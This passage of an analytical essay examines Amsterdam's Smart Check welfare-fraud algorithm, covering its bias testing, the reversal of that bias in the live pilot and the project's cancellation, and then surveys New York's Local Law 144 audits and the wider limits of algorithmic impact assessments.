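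Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, was mainly concerned about the risk of leaving things as they were, with caseworkers investigating too many people and treating some groups worse than others. He thought the city was being scientific, because it was prepared to find that the model didn't work. Caseworkers' views hardly appear in the published accounts, although fraud investigators helped build the model, which would partly replace caseworkers.

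In late 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. The council saw a different risk. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member. Two more meetings didn't persuade the council, and in March 2022 it advised the city to stop.

The council objected that inputs such as year of birth were discriminatory, that the city was using people's data without enough transparency or democratic control, and that the scheme was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, about 47 of the 1,582 applications in the later pilot would have been fraudulent. The model flagged 408, so at least 88 per cent of the flagged applications would not have been fraudulent. But the city was looking for errors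 as well as fraud, and counted a flag as correct if the application deserved a closer look. So the two sides judged the model by different standards, and also weighed privacy differently.

The city removed age and other variables from the inputs and continued the project, but this didn't address the argument about proportionality. De Koning doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the project, and said there was "too much emotion in that group". That may be true, but the proportionality argument didn't depend on emotion.

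Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, agreed with the council. He warned that correcting the model for one characteristic could leave it unfair to people with a combination of characteristics, such as migrant women, and that such bias would be hard to detect. He also doubted that it was legitimate to use other people's past behaviour to predict what an applicant would do.

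Elected politicians became involved late. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, learned of the project in March 2023, when the city had already been working on it for years. She felt that the city was informing the council rather than consulting it.

### The bias disappeared, then came back reversed

The city tested the model by running it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and having experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city also checked the caseworkers' own record for bias, which few organisations do.

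The city judged fairness by the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. For the original model, the share was 17.7 per cent among people without Dutch citizenship and 13.7 per cent among Dutch citizens. These are the groups that were more likely to be victims of a mistaken flag at each stage:

| | By nationality | By sex |
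|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, without the model | Dutch citizens | Women |
| Original model, in testing | People without Dutch citizenship, by about 30%; people with a non-Western nationality, almost twice as likely as Western nationals | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, in testing | Almost no difference | Men, about as much as before |
| Corrected model, in the live pilot | Dutch citizens | Women, by 22% |

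The correction reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 applicants with a non-Western nationality and 100 with a Western one, and that 60 of the non-Western applicants and 40 of the Western ones were marked as worth investigating. The developer can count each marked non-Western case as 0.83 of a case and each unmarked one as 1.25, and do the reverse for Western applicants. Each group then has 50 marked cases in 100 after weighting, so the model is less likely to associate anything typical of non-Western applicants with errors.

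In testing, the correction narrowed the gap between groups in how often people were wrongly flagged. As the mathematics of fairness would predict, it also widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. Lighthouse Reports found that the correction widened another gap, which the city hadn't checked for. The original model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the difference grew after the correction.

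In the live pilot, which ran from April to August 2023, the corrected model was biased again, this time in the opposite direction. It had the same pattern of bias as the caseworkers, but nobody could tell whether it was better or worse than they were. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there was nothing to compare it with.

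The evidence of bias was also weaker than the word "reversed" suggests. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and half of the applicants were women, a 22 per cent difference would mean about 112 mistaken flags among 791 women and 92 among 791 men. Chance would produce a gap at least this big about 13 per cent of the time if the model treated the sexes alike. On Openresearch.amsterdam, the city described its bias analysis as inconclusive, which seems fair.

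The city and Lighthouse Reports have a more serious dispute about whether the model worked at all. The city concluded that it outperformed the old method and reduced false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly led to more investigations and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved one. The city may have counted mistakes after staff had used the checklist, while the journalists counted the model's own flags, but neither account makes this clear.

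The Lighthouse Reports analysis also has limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed tests for the city to run and worked from the totals. The city couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures, which largely matched the city's internal reports.

### The decision to stop

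Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the project in late November 2023 on the grounds that the city could not exclude bias "with certainty". He later told the city council that he would have found a biased algorithm very difficult to justify, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The council agreed to the decision in April 2024. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

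De Koning had wanted about 12 more months, which would have added nearly 4,000 applications at the pilot's rate. If the difference between men and women had persisted, chance would no longer have plausibly explained it. But on the same assumptions as before, the model would have wrongly flagged about 500 more people in that time.

Çapkurt points out that nobody can exclude bias with certainty, and that the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable. Without a numerical limit, the model had no clear way to pass. A limit set before the pilot might have led to the same decision, but the developers would have known what they had to achieve, and applicants would have had something to dispute.

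### Did the assessment work?

It could be called a success because the city found a possible fault during a limited trial and dropped a project its staff had worked on for years. The developers had known from the start that uncorrected bias would end the project. The city also disclosed its code and test results, so outsiders could check them. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

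It could be called a failure because the people most exposed had asked the city to stop 20 months before it did. In the meantime, the city spent more money and put real applicants through the model. The Participation Council's main objection was that the scheme was disproportionate, but the alderman stopped it because of bias. If the pilot had shown equal error rates, the city might well have adopted Smart Check without answering that objection.

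The evidence supports each view about a different part of the assessment. Amsterdam tested its model well but did a poor job of deciding whether to have one. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Van der Vliet and other advocates thought the city should deal with the rising cost of living and the burden of reporting every change in circumstances. If the city had begun its assessment with the applicants' problems, it might have reached those ideas before anyone trained a model.

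It is also unclear whether dropping the model reduced harm. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly investigated women and Dutch citizens more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias but postponed it several times. In a 2024 draft letter, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, the city said it could not prevent bias, because everyone has some, and planned to add random checks to see how much bias mattered. Complaints were little help in measuring bias, as the city had registered only four since 2020 that mentioned discrimination in the subject description, perhaps because an applicant can't see how caseworkers treat other applicants.

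The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly, according to Gemeente Amsterdam (2024). There is no sign that the Participation Council's advice on Smart Check was the reason, but applicants lost the body that had objected on their behalf.

### New York's audit law

Amsterdam assessed its model voluntarily, so its case shows little about organisations that have to be forced. New York City offers better evidence about them. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish the results and notify applicants. Fines start at $500.

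In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for audit reports and notices, searching as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports (5 per cent) and 13 notices (3 per cent). The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because employers have a lot of discretion in deciding whether it covers their software. An outsider can't tell an exempt company from one that is ignoring the rules, a situation the researchers called "null compliance".

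The number of audits rose only slightly. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

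The state's auditors also looked at 32 companies that the city had already reviewed. They found at least 17 problems where the city had found one, Langley reports in *NYC Local Law 144*. The city agreed to adopt most of the state's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, so better enforcement might improve these figures. Each of the three writers works for a company that sells such audits.

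New York City has a similar weakness in its own use of AI. City & State (2026) reported in August on a state audit that criticised the city's reliance on agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That could mean agencies are reporting more completely, using more AI tools, or both.

Compliance wouldn't guarantee that an audit helped anybody. The law doesn't require an employer to act on the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. It therefore relies on applicants to pressure employers, but Consumer Reports' *New Research* concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the disclosures.

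### Would two assessors reach the same conclusion?

An assessment is a poor basis for a decision if another competent team would have reached the opposite result. New York's rules give auditors enough discretion for this to happen. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that auditors largely decide how to get access to a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can also leave out some periods of past data if the report discloses this.

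Suppose a tool approves 30 of 100 men in each half of a year, but 21 of 100 women in the first half and 27 of 100 in the second. An auditor could correctly report that women were approved 0.70 times as often as men using only the first half, 0.90 times as often using only the second, or 0.80 times as often using the whole year. The first figure is below the threshold set by the four-fifths rule of thumb, the second is above it, and the third is exactly at it.

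The data may also be unreliable. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data reliability, the choice of metrics and the demographic groups covered among the problems they met when building software for these audits. They work for an audit firm, so they have an interest in more thorough auditing but also direct experience of the difficulties.

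Assessors can disagree even about what kind of system they are assessing. Amsterdam's court of audit, which checks the city's work, examined three city algorithms, including one for detecting illegal subletting. The city had concluded that none of them involved profiling, which would bring extra legal duties, but the court concluded that all three did. According to Çapkurt, the court suspected that officials and suppliers avoided the word "profiling" because it sounded bad.

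These examples probably exaggerate the problem, because disagreements get more attention than agreements. A proper test would give several teams the same system and documents, have them work independently, and compare their findings. No study of this kind seems to have been published for full assessments covering all the characteristics and parties.

Such a study would also have to allow for agreement by chance, which can make assessors look far more consistent than they are. If two assessors each approve 80 per cent of systems at random, they will agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A common correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the assessors agree on 80 per cent of systems, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

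### Do assessments reduce harm?

Nobody knows how much harm full assessments prevent. Canada has published results from its scored questionnaire for years, and they show how a department described its system and which safeguards it promised. They don't show whether the safeguards worked, or what the department would have done without the questionnaire. A low score might mean the questionnaire led a department to design a safer system, or that the system was never very risky.

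The evidence on the NIST framework is no better. Companies and agencies describe how they use it, but no study appears to compare the harm their systems cause with the harm from similar systems elsewhere. In the 2023 document, NIST left evaluation of the framework's effectiveness to future work.

A simple comparison would be misleading anyway, because organisations that volunteer for a demanding framework are probably more careful to begin with. Random assignment would solve that problem but require many systems. Suppose 5 per cent of systems cause a serious incident each year and a full assessment halves the rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would have to follow about 900 assessed systems and 900 others for a year. They would also need reliable records of incidents, which mostly don't exist.

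Narrower questions about assessments are easier to answer. A government could publish how many proposed systems its departments changed, delayed or abandoned after an assessment, and why. It could also randomly choose which low-risk systems get an independent review, then compare error rates and complaints for reviewed and unreviewed systems a year later. This would show whether assessments improve ordinary decisions, but not whether they prevent rare disasters.

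### Paperwork, or a shield from blame?

Critics suspect that many assessments add paperwork but change nothing else. De Zwart said that Amsterdam had used "all the tools in the responsible-AI tool kit" and had still pursued a fundamentally bad idea. IJmker appreciated the care behind the city's many protocols, but worried that they had obscured political questions that "you cannot put into a checkbox", such as when profiling is justified.

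Paperwork can also do harm by making a project look more widely accepted than it is. A lawyer may confirm that a city can lawfully use its data, a statistician that the code works, and a security specialist that the servers are safe. Together, their signatures look like approval of the project, which officials can point to if something goes wrong, even if nobody asked the specialists whether the city should score applicants at all.

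Fear of blame doesn't always work against applicants, though. Groot Wassink evidently expected that he, not Deloitte or the data commission, would have to answer for a biased algorithm, and this seems to have been part of why he stopped it. A signature protects officials less from blame when the public knows who made the decision and can see the evidence.

Publishing assessments is therefore one way to answer the critics. Çapkurt could examine Smart Check only because Amsterdam had published so much about it, and she notes that outsiders can't verify an assessment without reading it. But published information also needs updating. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, correctly lists Smart Check as out of use. However, it still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics,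 and it omits what happened in the pilot.

Independent review is another response, and it works best when reviewers test the system itself. In Nissewaard, a Dutch municipality, the research organisation TNO found that a program for detecting welfare fraud gave different results for identical inputs, and that outsiders could hardly check whether the supplier was following the rules. The municipality stopped using the program, according to a government answer to the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

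Rotterdam's internal auditors were more positive about the city's welfare model. According to another government answer to the Tweede Kamer, they thought the developers had considered carefully how to prevent bias, for example by leaving out nationality. Lighthouse Reports later tested the model and found it biased against women, parents and people who weren't native speakers of Dutch. The auditors could tell little about whom the model would flag from the developers' good intentions and sensible choice of inputs.

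Even a good review needs someone with the power to act on it. Nissewaard and Amsterdam stopped because officials who could refuse a system received evidence they found hard to ignore. Amsterdam's Participation Council had no such power, so its advice could change the inputs but not end the project. Giving every advisory group a veto would create the problems described earlier. A more modest rule would prevent a city from starting a live trial over such a group's objection until its elected council had debated the objection and voted. In Amsterdam, elected politicians would then have had to consider whether the model was proportionate before it scored any real applicants.
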